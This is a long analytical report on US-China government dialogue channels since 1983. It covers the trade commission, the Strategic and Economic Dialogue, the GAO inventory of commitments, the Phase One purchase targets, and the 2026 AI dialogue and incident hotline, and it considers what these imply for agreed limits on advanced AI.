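# Dialogue mechanisms between the United States and China, their results, and what they imply for limits on advanced AI

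## The kinds of channel and how to tell whether one worked

The United States and China have had official channels for talking to each other for more than forty years. A joint commission on trade dates from 1983. Later channels have dealt with economic policy, climate, computer hacking, encounters between warships and aircraft, and nuclear weapons. Many were standing dialogues, meaning channels with named leads, an agenda and an expectation of repeated meetings, rather than single negotiations or summits. Some lasted decades and others barely a year.

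In 2026 the two governments were adding channels quickly. Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, the first visit by a US president since 2017, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that a fourth meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The meetings produced a Board of Trade, a Board of Investment, a trade truce running to 10 January 2027 and a government channel on artificial intelligence. The American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls that channel the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for the technology. The Chinese list of outcomes,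 in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

When the leaders agreed on the two boards in May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that they had offered few details on how the boards would differ from existing trade dialogues. This makes the record of the earlier channels relevant, but it is hard to judge without first establishing who can decide what and what counts as a result.

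### Layers of contact

Leaders' summits are the highest-level channel. Two leaders can settle a matter their ministries have argued over for years and order their governments to act on it. But the Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour, which leaves little time for drafting, and some of what leaders agree is never written down. After Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained this. Summits also depend on who holds office. Trump's promise to Xi that there would never be a problem applied only "as long as you and I are in charge."

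Cabinet-level dialogues exist because lower-level talks kept stalling. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary who led the American side of one from 2006, recalled "perhaps a hundred diffuse low-level exchanges" before it. By his account, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED)* (2015), each American department lobbied its Chinese counterpart separately and often got little, because a Chinese ministry frequently lacked the authority to change policy alone. Bringing many ministers together solved that problem but made the meetings large, with about 400 Chinese officials attending the June 2015 round in Washington. Critics at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had already complained in 2013 that ceremony was overwhelming substance and that the pressure to announce something every year was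 crowding out longer-term work.

In working groups, officials below cabinet rank meet on one subject between higher-level meetings. Officers from both militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. They reviewed a year's practice under the rules for encounters at sea and in the air and agreed an agenda for the 2027 working group meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). Such a group cannot concede anything its superiors have not authorised, but it may outlast a friendship between presidents. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told AP in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the emphasis on working-level contact in September looked like an effort to make the current calm last.

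In technical exchanges, specialists compare how each side handles a problem, and neither side has to promise anything. The benefits can come later, after the exchange has ended. *U.S.-China Trade* (2014), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives an example. In 2009 the two countries held a programme on who is legally liable when people infringe copyright online. China made commitments on the subject in 2010 and 2012. Its Supreme People's Court then published an interpretation under which those who facilitate online infringement share the liability for it.

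Hotlines are for passing on urgent messages, not for making decisions. Before 2014, according to Yicai Global's *The Case for Sustained Sino-US Engagement* (2021), NASA could reach its Chinese counterparts only by fax, a poor way to warn of an imminent collision in orbit. A direct link between an American military space centre and a Beijing institute later made such warnings routine. The AI incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is also a hotline, for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), it was not yet operational in mid-November, and the governments still communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials.

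Unofficial dialogue includes talks among scholars, former officials or scientists. Diplomats call it "Track 2", or "Track 1.5" when serving officials attend in a private capacity. Participants can try out ideas that no government has endorsed, but they can't make binding commitments. The boundary between unofficial and official dialogue is blurry. For example, Anews (2026) reported that a "political dialogue" in Beijing a week before the Shenzhen summit brought American party representatives, strategists and business people together with Chinese government agencies as well as think tanks and universities.

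### Who speaks for each side

Liu Haixing, head of the International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, hosted that Beijing dialogue. No American official holds a comparable post. In China the party stands above the state, so the Chinese official whose title matches an American official's is often not the one who holds the power.

The problem is worst between the militaries. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the Chinese armed forces, and the defence minister traditionally sits on it. Defense One (2024) reported that Admiral Dong Jun, who became minister in late 2023, did not get a seat on the commission at the party Central Committee's Third Plenum in July 2024, nor the rank of State Councilor that usually goes with the job. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) likened the post to a "chief foreign liaison officer" and judged Dong's talks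 with the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, a "serious mismatch".

Austin had tried to avoid that mismatch. In 2021 he tried three times to arrange talks with the commission's vice chairman, Xu Qiliang, and failed each time, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). His predecessor James Mattis had met Xu three years earlier. Beijing wanted Austin to speak to the then defence minister, Wei Fenghe, and Chinese media accused him of ignoring protocol. He eventually spoke to Wei, but Amber Wang of the *South China Morning Post* reported that the dispute had delayed the call by more than a year. Diplomats also disagree over whose rank matches whose. BloombergQuint's *How Diplomatic Snubs Highlight Frayed China-U.S. Ties* describes how a trip by the US deputy secretary of state, Wendy Sherman, stalled in 2021 because she was offered a meeting with a vice foreign minister whom Washington did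 not consider her equal. She went after the foreign minister was added to her schedule.

Sometimes the two sides fix a mismatch by changing who leads the talks. China's commerce minister co-chaired the trade commission set up in 1983 until 2003. In 2004 a vice premier took over, and on the American side the US Trade Representative joined the commerce secretary as co-chair. According to GAO, both governments wanted to deal with high-priority disputes more effectively.

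Washington's difficulty is rivalry between departments. The Treasury's Bessent has handled AI with Vice Premier He Lifeng, but the Commerce Department runs the export controls on advanced AI chips, and it tightened them on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. Bessent had spoken of differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over those controls, then played them down, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He Lifeng therefore cannot assume that Bessent controls the export policy China cares about. A planned memorandum on preventing military accidents has also moved slowly because of differing views inside the administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*.

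### Channels since 1979

The table lists the main government channels by start date. An open-ended date means the arrangement has no agreed end, though its meetings may have lapsed for years at a time.

| Years | Channel | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Bilateral trade agreement | The basis for later trade talks, with no standing dialogue of its own |
| 1983–2016 | Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade | Market access and trade disputes |
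| 1994–1998 | Exchanges between weapons laboratories | Security of nuclear materials |
| 1998– | Presidential hotline | Crisis calls between leaders |
| 1998– | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Safety of ships and aircraft |
| 2005–2008 | Senior Dialogue | Political and security questions |
| 2006–2008 | Strategic Economic Dialogue | Long-term economic policy |
| 2008– | Defence telephone link | Calls between defence leaders |
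| 2009–2016 | Strategic and Economic Dialogue | Nearly everything, in two tracks |
| 2010–2016 | Consultation on People-to-People Exchange | Education, culture, science |
| 2013–2016 | Climate Change Working Group | Emissions and clean energy |
| 2015–2016 | High-level dialogue on cybercrime | Commercial hacking |
| 2017 | Comprehensive Dialogue | Four tracks replacing the 2009 dialogue |
| 2020– | Crisis communications working group | Military crises |
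| 2021– | Working group on climate action in the 2020s | Methane, energy, emissions targets |
| 2023 | Arms control consultations | Nuclear weapons |
| 2023– | Economic and financial working groups | Macroeconomic and financial policy |
| 2024 | Intergovernmental talks on AI | AI risks |
| 2025– | Economic and trade consultations | Tariffs and export controls |
| 2026– | Board of Trade, Board of Investment | Non-sensitive goods; investment |
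| 2026– | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI risks and benefits |

### Four levels of outcome

People who disagree about whether these channels worked are often using different standards of success. A channel can succeed at four levels: the two sides meet, they write down a commitment, they carry it out, and their behaviour differs from what it would have been without the channel.

In an invented example, two governments quarrel because each keeps changing its fruit import rules overnight, leaving cargoes to rot at the dock. In spring their officials meet to discuss the problem, which is the first level. In summer both governments promise in a joint statement to publish new fruit rules sixty days before the rules take effect, so there is now a written commitment. Over the following year one government issues twelve such rules, ten with the full notice and two with a week's, so it has mostly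 carried out its promise.

The fourth level is whether the channel changed anything. If the ministry had decided a year before the talks to give sixty days' notice of every food rule, it would have done so without them, and the talks would have achieved nothing at this level, however good the record on the third. If instead fruit rules now came with notice while meat rules, which the promise leaves out, still came without it, that would be decent evidence that the talks mattered.

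Real outcome lists mix the levels. The strategic half of the 2012 Strategic and Economic Dialogue issued a list of "specific outcomes" ("The World and Japan" Database, 2012) that counts discussion at the meeting as a result, since its first item says the two sides reviewed earlier meetings between their leaders. Even written commitments can be unclear when each government writes its own version. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) compared the accounts of the May 2026 summit and found that the White House fact sheet mentioned rare earths, the metals over which China had imposed export controls, but China's main diplomatic readout did not.

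It can be hard to find out whether a promise was kept. GAO looked up ten Chinese commitments on software from 2008 to 2011 in the US government's own reports on trade barriers and could not clearly establish the status of most of them, even though these were commercial promises and American companies had every reason to complain if they were broken. Verification means checking that the other side keeps a promise without relying on its word. This is easy for the fruit rules, since anyone can read the date on a published notice, but much harder for a promise about what happens inside a laboratory or a military network.

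Before the September 2026 summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, argued that the summit's success would depend on Chinese actions and not on "symbolic deliverables". That is a sensible demand for the third level, although it leaves out whether Washington keeps its own commitments. Defenders of dialogue answer that meetings are valuable in themselves, because officials who know each other can contain disputes they cannot solve. They may be right, but this claim about the fourth level also needs evidence.

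### The problem of cause

The most thorough attempt to supply that evidence is the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *Lessons Learned from the U.S.-China S&ED* (2021), which presents an audit of nearly 1,000 commitments from 2010 to 2016. The audit drew on documents and interviews with people involved. One of the researchers, Daniel Jasper, said that China had kept the "vast majority" of its commitments. Some interviewees were former US officials who had worked on the dialogue and could be expected to think well of it.

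Even if the count is right, it stops at the third level. Yicai Global's summary lists among the dialogue's successes a rise in Chinese consumption from 49 to 55 percent of GDP and an almost two-thirds cut in American deficit spending. But China had its own reasons to rely less on exports after the 2008 financial crisis, and the crisis had enlarged the American deficit, which was likely to shrink as the economy recovered. Annual meetings probably account for little of either change. A government may promise what it already meant to do and get diplomatic credit for it.

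Negotiators also choose what to promise. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two sides might want to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show more results and build trust. This is reasonable diplomacy, but it means that a high rate of kept promises partly reflects how easy the promises were.

Timing also makes it hard to tell whether a channel worked, because governments tend to open channels when relations are already improving. The boards, the AI dialogue and the return of talks between senior military commanders all came in a year of truce and repeated summits, so if 2027 goes smoothly, the reason could be either the channels or the better relations that led to them. The same problem arises when channels close. The audit's sponsors regret that the dialogues halted in 2017 and see the later breakdown as partly a result, but an administration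 set on confrontation would have dropped the dialogues and raised tariffs anyway.

Lists of outcomes can also understate what a channel achieved. If two navies avoid a collision because their officers had met in Shanghai, no list will record it. The best evidence that a channel worked would be a government doing something it had previously refused to do, soon after a promise and at some disadvantage to itself. Such cases are rare. The copyright ruling comes fairly close, since the exchange came first, then the commitments, then the ruling, but the claim that the commitments led to the ruling comes from what US officials told GAO.

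### Suspension and linkage

A side suspends a channel when it refuses to meet because of an event outside the channel. Cancelling a meeting is easy, quick and public, so it is a tempting way to show anger. As a result, a channel meant for periods of tension may close just when tension rises. The commanders' talks that resumed in September 2026 had been suspended for two years. Dialogues can also lapse without being suspended, as in 2017, when a new US administration let old ones end because it did not value them.

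Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on concessions, or on the absence of offence, in another. At Sherman's meetings in Tianjin in July 2021, the Chinese side asked the United States to drop its request to extradite Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the telecoms company Huawei, whom Canada had detained. Her release that September removed what Yicai Global called a major stumbling block in the whole relationship. The two practices often occur together. China was reluctant to let its defence minister, Li Shangfu, meet Austin while Li was under US sanctions imposed in 2018. Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, said in The Express Tribune that Beijing thought dialogue "must be on equal terms". Washington saw the sanctions as a response to arms purchases from Russia, unrelated to preventing accidents at sea.

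Observers disagree about whether a broad agenda makes this better or worse. The 2021 audit found that the size of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue helped it survive individual quarrels, since neither side wanted to lose the whole dialogue over one of them. But a broad agenda also gives the two sides more issues to trade against each other, and when such a dialogue stops, work on all of its issues stops too.

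### What counts as a limit on advanced AI

Limits on advanced AI are agreed restrictions on building, training or deploying the most capable systems. Examples would be a joint pause or a joint ceiling on the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. The Super Intelligence Dialogue, as both governments describe it, is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the incident channel is for passing warnings. The understanding on human control of military decisions is a rule about use, and it would leave both countries free to build whatever they like. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition". American chip controls restrict what Chinese developers can build, but Washington imposes them without China's agreement.

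Some in American politics are pressing for real limits. After the Shenzhen summit, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Trump, by contrast, has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, though he also says "we have to watch it".

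## The trade commission and the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, 1983 to 2016

The two governments have talked longest about trade and economic policy, and those talks are the most fully documented. Before 2017, most of them took place in three channels: the Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade, Henry Paulson's Strategic Economic Dialogue, and the much larger Strategic and Economic Dialogue that replaced Paulson's in 2009.

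### How the channels worked

The commission dealt with particular obstacles to trade. Its 16 working groups, made up of officials from both countries, covered industries such as steel and problems such as intellectual property. Their work led up to a plenary meeting, which the two countries took turns hosting. The plenary was meant to be annual, but the one in December 2012 was only the twenty-third in almost thirty years. GAO found that some working groups were much busier than others. The intellectual property group met twice a year, while the steel group had met four times since 2005. From 2010 the two sides also held a mid-year review, run by deputies, to check on selected promises and propose results for the next plenary. The International Trade Administration's *United States Encourages China to Open More Markets For U.S. Goods* (2012) reports that a US under secretary of commerce and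 a deputy trade representative co-chaired the July 2012 review with a Chinese vice minister.

Paulson's dialogue covered the big economic questions but not political ones. He met a Chinese vice premier, first Wu Yi and later Wang Qishan, twice a year. In April 2009 Barack Obama and Hu Jintao set up a successor that covered both kinds and met once a year. The US secretary of state and China's state councillor for foreign affairs led its strategic track, which included work on climate. The US treasury secretary and a vice premier led the economic track, where trade and investment was one of four "pillars", alongside macroeconomic cooperation, global economic governance and financial markets.

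The commission therefore produced more concrete results than Paulson's dialogue. In 2008, China agreed at the commission's plenary to let seven American poultry plants resume exports immediately, while the dialogue produced a joint statement against protectionism.

Each annual meeting ended with a list of outcomes. For the two-track dialogue, the US Treasury gathered priorities from other American agencies and exchanged them with the Chinese side. The two governments then negotiated a joint fact sheet until the meeting, and both had to accept every word. Negotiators for the commission also worked on its commitments until the last moment, but the US government wrote the fact sheet alone and sometimes added complaints. When China lowered the capital it required of telecoms companies in 2008, the US government wrote that the requirement was "still far higher than international norms". US trade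 officials told GAO that neither list was a legal instrument but that the commitments were serious.

### The 2014 inventory

Three members of Congress asked GAO what China had promised in these meetings and what the promises had achieved. GAO found 298 Chinese commitments on trade and investment, 184 from the commission since 2004 and 114 from the two dialogues since 2007. It published their full text in its *JCCT List* and *S&ED List*.

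The total depends heavily on how GAO counted. GAO generally treated each bullet point in the commission's fact sheets as one commitment. Until 2013 the dialogue's fact sheets were written in paragraphs, which GAO split into separate commitments when they contained more than one action or a separate deadline. It included joint commitments but left out those the United States made alone. A commitment that China made in three different years was counted three times. GAO accepted that there was no single correct method.

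| | Commission, 2004–2012 | Two dialogues, 2007–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 184 | 114 |
| Joint with the United States | 24% | 75% |
| About a specific industry | 110 | 11 |
| Most common subjects | Intellectual property (62), technical and regulatory barriers (45) | Investment (30), multilateral issues (26), transparency (24) |
| With a deadline | 32 (17%) | 21 (18%) |

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) objected that counting commitments could mislead, because some matter far more than others. For example, a 2008 entry recording that both sides "expressed satisfaction" with their discussions on agriculture counts the same as a 2009 entry in which China agreed to stop requiring local content in wind turbines.

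Only 53 of the 298 commitments had a deadline, and about ten of the commission's 32 deadlines were only for further talks, seminars or exchanges, such as resuming discussions on beef in the first week of January 2011. US officials told GAO that they expected China to carry out many of the undated commitments by the next annual meeting and regarded others as ongoing. An ongoing commitment, such as a promise to treat foreign investors fairly, never falls due, so it is hard to say when China has broken it.

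Deadlines could also slip without anyone admitting it. In 2005 China promised that all central, provincial and local government offices would use only licensed software by the end of that year. In 2011 it promised to finish the switch in provincial offices by the middle of 2012 and in city and county offices by 2013.

American record-keeping was poor. The agencies had no single document for tracking either dialogue's trade commitments. One Commerce Department employee kept a spreadsheet on the commission for personal use, and the State Department had one for the strategic track. USTR told GAO that the public could find the information in nine trade reports, but GAO searched them and found many commitments missing. USTR wrote in one 2013 report that it could not verify whether China had finished the provincial software programme, then stated in another report a month later that China had finished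 it.

Some of this vagueness was deliberate, because officials did not want to publish anything that would weaken their position in ongoing talks. They also had trouble measuring results. A government can remove one trade barrier and put up another, so some people in Congress and industry wanted to measure exports or sales instead. Officials could name only one commitment with such a measure, a 2012 pledge about sales of legitimate goods and services that depend on intellectual property.

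Better tracking would not have shown whether the promises China kept achieved much. China repeatedly promised to submit offers to join the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, which opens public contracts to foreign bidders. It kept those promises with offers in 2010, 2011 and 2012, but USTR judged that the 2011 offer left out too many state-owned enterprises. China had still not joined when GAO reported in early 2014, so American companies had no guaranteed access to its public contracts.

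### Online copyright: a promise kept

The commission's promise on online copyright led to a clearer result. After the 2009 exchange between specialists, China announced at the December 2010 plenary that its judiciary was studying a "judicial interpretation", a text in which the Supreme People's Court tells lower courts how to apply a law. Both governments agreed to support its early completion, though they set no date, and specified that it should make anyone who facilitated online infringement "equally liable" for it.

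Two years later, the wording had changed to "jointly liable" and China had set a deadline. USTR's *23rd JCCT*, the American list of outcomes from the December 2012 plenary, records China's announcement that the court would publish the interpretation before the end of the year. The court published it, and the new rules took effect on 1 January 2013.

This is one of the better results in the inventory, but the dates limit how much of it can be credited to the commission. In December 2012 China promised to publish the rule within weeks, so the text was presumably finished or nearly so. The judiciary had also begun its study before the 2010 promise. It seems likely that the talks influenced the rule's content, and perhaps how quickly it came out, but they probably weren't the reason China wrote one.

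### Technology transfer: a promise repeated

Forced technology transfer means making a foreign company hand over know-how, often to a Chinese partner, as the price of selling or investing in China. China's WTO commitments already ruled this out. American officials nevertheless asked China to renounce it again and again, and by the end of 2012 the pledge had gone through several versions:

- In May 2010 both countries reaffirmed that companies should settle the terms of technology transfer between themselves.
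- In 2011 they repeated this in the dialogue. At the commission's plenary that year China added that it "does not and will not" maintain measures that mandate transfer, and that its rules on electric and other new energy vehicles did not require it.
- In February 2012 China promised not to make technology transfer a precondition for market access. In May the two sides promised intensive discussions on how China would carry this out.
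- In December 2012 China reaffirmed the pledge and promised to correct any central or local documents that contradicted it.

USTR's *Chinese Technology Transfer Policies and Practices* (2018) counted at least eight such commitments since 2010 and concluded that the practice had continued. USTR was building a case, since the report came from an investigation under Section 301, a US law that allows retaliation against unfair trade practices, and became the basis for tariffs. But a US report covering 2012, reproduced by the USC U.S.-China Institute, had already cited confidential accounts from foreign companies that officials at times demanded technology in return for approving an investment, even though no Chinese law required it.

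The pledge was very hard to enforce because the demands were unwritten. Correcting documents, as China promised in December 2012, doesn't stop an official from making a demand in a private meeting. The companies that could prove such demands often stay anonymous, so outsiders can't check their accounts. China also denies the charge. After USTR updated its findings in November 2018, a foreign ministry spokesman referred to the "so-called issues" of stolen technology and forced transfer, according to Tax Notes' *China's Unfair Trade Practices Continue, U.S. Finds*.

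The copyright promise was also easier to keep, since it only required one court to publish one text. The technology promise required officials across the country to give up a useful way of getting foreign know-how while their government was telling them to get more of it. Under a national plan for 2006 to 2020, the government aimed to cut dependence on foreign technology in chosen sectors to below 30 percent, and an annual meeting was unlikely to outweigh that policy.

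It is less clear that anything else would have worked. According to the law firm SLW, China made the pledge again in the trade agreement of January 2020, while under heavy tariffs. In late 2025 the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), an American trade group, told USTR that the pressure on companies had grown over seven years of tariffs. CTA opposes tariffs on its members' products, so it has a reason to stress their failure.

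### The currency

China's exchange rate was one of the main American grievances, but it is not among the 298 commitments because GAO covered only the trade and investment pillar. A weak yuan makes Chinese goods cheaper abroad and foreign goods more expensive in China, and many in Congress blamed it for the trade deficit. Defenders of the dialogues often count the yuan's later rise as a success.

In July 2005, China dropped its fixed rate of about 8.28 yuan to the dollar and let the currency rise. Paulson's dialogue did not meet until December 2006. American pressure may still have mattered, since senators had been threatening a 27.5 percent tariff on Chinese goods, but that pressure came from outside any dialogue.

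The dialogue is more likely to have affected the pace of the yuan's rise. The yuan gained about 6 percent between July 2005 and the first meeting, then about 14 percent more by July 2008, roughly twice as fast. But inflation in China was also rising, and a stronger currency makes imports cheaper, so Beijing had its own reason to let the yuan rise faster.

Then the financial crisis hit Chinese exports, and China held the rate near 6.83 yuan to the dollar for almost two years, through three rounds of dialogue. It let the yuan rise again in June 2010, less than a month after the last of those rounds but also a week before a G20 summit where it could expect criticism. The yuan reached about 6.05 by early 2014, but by the end of 2016 it had lost all its gains since 2010. These changes match the state of China's economy much better than the dates of the meetings.

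### The American critics

GAO closed its recommendation for clearer reporting after USTR improved some reports and named its annual report on China's WTO compliance as the comprehensive source on dialogue commitments. These annual reports later became the main statement of the case against the dialogues. USTR's *2018 Report to Congress On China's WTO Compliance* (2019) described a "consistent pattern" in which the United States raised a concern, China promised to address it, and China did not keep its promise.

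On this view the meetings did harm, because delay helped China. In one of USTR's examples, China repeatedly promised timely, science-based reviews of new genetically modified crops, but its regulators kept working slowly while Chinese companies built up their own capabilities. In another, China committed to open its electronic payments market by 2006 and lost a WTO case about it in 2012, but USTR wrote that in early 2019 there was still no foreign payment company doing domestic business there.

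The dialogues also gave American officials a reason to accept weak promises. The Diplomat's *US GAO More Oversight Needed for China's Trade Commitments* (2014) observed that US administrations tended to stress progress in economic relations and that commitments like these were an important part of that message. Officials could list even a reaffirmed promise on the fact sheet. Open Legal Blog Archive's *China and U.S. Make Technology-Related Commitments at 23rd JCCT* (2013) noted that cynics had heard the same commitments at earlier plenaries, with little effect.

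The pattern USTR describes is real, but its report does not show how common it was. The office chose a small sample of failures, and several were breaches of WTO rules, not of promises made in a dialogue. USTR had also changed its tone. Its *2016 Report to Congress On China's WTO Compliance* opened by describing a dramatic expansion of trade, with American goods exports to China up 505 percent since 2001. Hong Xiaodong of China's commerce ministry stressed this change in his response to the 2017 edition, arguing that it contradicted 15 earlier, more favourable reports and judged China by American law instead of WTO rules, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Commerce Ministry Condemns US Report on China WTO Compliance*.

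The 2021 audit of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue found that China kept most of its promises, but the critics could still be right about the most valuable ones.

### What China wanted

The inventory is one-sided because GAO left out promises the United States made alone. But the joint commitments show some of what China asked for, and China also had to ask repeatedly.

China also asked for "market economy status". When American investigators decide whether Chinese goods are unfairly cheap, they treat China as a non-market economy and replace Chinese prices and costs with figures from another country, which usually leads to higher duties. In 2008 the United States agreed to work towards granting the status "in an expeditious manner", and it made similar promises in 2011 and 2013. It was still refusing in 2018, when Wei Jianguo, a former Chinese vice minister of commerce, cited the refusal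 in Yicai Global's *Experts Say China Is Biggest Victim of Unfair Trade* as evidence that Washington was the one ignoring WTO rules.

China also wanted to buy more advanced American technology. The two sides adopted guidelines on high-technology trade in 2007 and promised in almost every later year to follow them, draw up an action plan or discuss export controls. On this issue, the United States was the side making soothing promises about a policy it regarded as a matter of national security. After the 2012 plenary, Chinese media complained that Washington had promised more high-technology exports before and not delivered. Rebecca Blank, the acting US commerce secretary, said at the time that the United States would not ease controls on anything on its munitions list.

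Other Chinese requests were defensive. In 2008 the United States agreed to consider China's written comments on new rules for screening foreign investment. In 2013 it agreed to discuss parts of an American spending law that concerned China. For Beijing, the dialogues were partly a way to restrain Congress and American regulators. They also showed that the two countries met as equals. Chinese officials tended to describe trade disputes as normal and consultation as the proper way to handle them, provided there was "mutual respect," as the spokesman who rejected USTR's 2018 findings put it. By that standard, a meeting succeeded if it kept a dispute from growing, even if the dispute returned to the agenda a year later.

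### What participants say in defence

Paulson defends his dialogue partly by pointing to the 2008 financial crisis. China then owned hundreds of billions of dollars in bonds from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies close to collapse. In his memoir *On the Brink* (2010), Paulson wrote that Russian officials had proposed to China that they sell some of their holdings together to force Washington into a rescue. China refused. Paulson already knew Wang Qishan and other Chinese officials well and could call them to explain what the Treasury was doing.

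That contact was surely useful, but it is hard to know how much it changed. China had strong reasons to refuse even without any dialogue, because a mass sale would have cut the value of its own bonds and hurt its biggest export market. It also remained heavily exposed to US debt. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Trade Issues* (2014) put China's holdings of US Treasury securities at $1.3 trillion in October 2013, more than those of any other foreign country.

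Another defence of the dialogue is that it helped Chinese ministries coordinate. Paulson had found that single ministries could rarely change Chinese policy, and a fixed meeting date with a vice premier in the chair gave them a reason to settle their differences. The investment treaty may be the best example. In 2008 the two countries agreed to start negotiating one. They reaffirmed this every year but made little progress, partly because the United States was reviewing its own model treaty until April 2012. In July 2013 China accepted two major terms. The treaty would cover foreign companies before they entered the Chinese market as well as after, and it would open every sector that China did not expressly list as an exception.

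Many Chinese agencies stood to lose power over investment approvals under those terms, so it seems unlikely that a lower-level group could have won China's agreement. But China was also preparing a free trade zone in Shanghai that year to test a new way of regulating foreign investment, and its leaders may have used the American talks to push through a reform they already wanted. The treaty was still unsigned in 2017, when the Trump administration replaced both the commission and the dialogue with a new channel. GAO noted that USTR had no defined role in the new channel.

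## Trade talks under tariff pressure, 2017 to 2026

The two governments rarely used the channel that replaced their old dialogues in 2017. From 2018 the United States relied mainly on tariffs to win concessions from China, and in 2025 China retaliated by restricting exports of metals that American factories need. Officials still met, often for days at a time, but usually to end or postpone a measure that one government had just imposed.

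### The four dialogues of 2017

Trump and Xi agreed to start the Comprehensive Dialogue in April 2017 at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. It had four tracks, covering diplomacy and security, the economy, law enforcement and cybersecurity, and social and cultural issues. They also gave their officials 100 days to produce early results on trade.

Some results came quickly. In June China reopened its market to American beef, which it had banned in 2003 over mad cow disease. It also renewed an earlier promise to let American companies apply for licences in the electronic payments market.

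The economic track met in Washington on 19 July, just after the 100 days ended. The American side wanted a commitment to cut the trade deficit and did not get one. The two sides cancelled their press conferences and issued no joint statement. The Financial Times reported that Trump had turned down a Chinese offer to cut steel capacity, although his commerce secretary supported it. On 18 August USTR opened the Section 301 investigation that led to the tariffs.

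The economic track never met again. The law enforcement and social tracks met once each, in the autumn of 2017, and the diplomatic track held its second and last meeting in November 2018. The channel seems to have ended because Trump did not want the kind of concession it could deliver, not because of its design, which included cabinet-level leaders and a clear agenda.

### Phase One: targets instead of consultation

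In July 2018 the United States put a 25 percent tariff on Chinese goods worth about $34 billion a year. China retaliated, and Washington widened its tariffs in steps. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2025), the American tariffs eventually covered about $370 billion of imports and the Chinese tariffs $110 billion.

Negotiators came close to a broad agreement in early 2019. Jamieson Greer, who took part and is now the US Trade Representative, said in May 2026 that the draft had dealt with industrial subsidies. He said it "went all the way to the top in China" and came back with changes that made clear China would not accept such reforms (Li, 2026, *US Says Decades of Trying to Convince Beijing to Rectify Trade Practices*). Washington raised tariffs again in May 2019, and in January 2020 the two governments signed a narrower deal. They called it Phase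 One because they expected to settle the harder issues later, but they never did.

GAO had found that almost none of China's earlier commitments came with a measure of success. The *Phase One Agreement* (2020) had very precise ones. China had to raise its purchases of American goods and services above their 2017 level by at least these amounts, in billions of dollars:

| | 2020 | 2021 | Both years |
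|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | 32.9 | 44.8 | 77.7 |
| Agricultural goods | 12.5 | 19.5 | 32.0 |
| Energy | 18.5 | 33.9 | 52.4 |
| Services | 12.8 | 25.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 76.7 | 123.3 | 200.0 |

The two governments agreed to judge the result by their official trade statistics, so outsiders could check it too. Chad Bown (2020), an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington, did so every month. He totaled China's purchases of the listed goods separately from Chinese customs records and US Census Bureau export records, and compared each total with the annual target prorated by month. The South China Morning Post reported that for January to May 2021, China had reached 69 percent of the target by Chinese data and 62 percent by American data.

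The final result was not close. With the 2017 purchases included, China's target was $227.9 billion for 2020 and $274.5 billion for 2021, according to Cattle Range's *China Bought None of the $200 Billion It Promised from the U.S* (2022), a summary of Bown's study. Over the two years China bought $288.8 billion of the promised $502.4 billion, or 57 percent. If it had simply bought as much each year as in 2017, the total would have been about $302 billion, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion. USTR started from a larger total of $535 billion and found a shortfall of $217 billion, which gives nearly the same percentage. (The Congressional Research Service briefing puts the shortfall at 57 percent, apparently confusing what China bought with what it didn't.)

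China's commerce ministry maintains that China fulfilled the agreement. In Xinhua's *China hopes U.S. will view implementation of phase-one trade deal objectively, rationally*, the ministry cites the pandemic and complains that Washington tightened export controls and restricted investment. The pandemic, which spread within weeks of the signing, was bad luck. It stopped most travel, and spending by Chinese tourists and students in America counts as a U.S. service export. But the targets were also extreme, since meeting them would have required China to buy about 80 percent more in 2021 than in 2017.

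Bown also estimated that American exports to China would have been 19 percent higher with neither the trade war nor the deal, according to FreightWaves' *Grading Trump's China trade deal*. The estimate depends on a guess about how trade would have grown, but it suggests that American exporters lost more from the tariffs than they gained from the deal's promises.

The purchase targets also conflicted with what Washington had sought since the 1980s. The agreement stated that Chinese buyers would act on commercial considerations, but it also guaranteed how much they would buy. Project Syndicate's *Bury the US-China Trade Agreement* welcomed the failure to meet the targets, because China could have met them only by using the opaque state controls over companies that American firms had complained about for years.

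China did better on promises that its regulators could carry out alone. It agreed to let Americans fully own securities and fund management companies from 1 April 2020, and it did. But its securities regulator had already announced in October 2019 that it would lift the foreign ownership limit for fund managers on 1 April 2020 and for securities firms in December 2020. The agreement therefore opened securities firms to full ownership about eight months earlier than planned, but did not change the date for fund managers.

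### The dispute procedure

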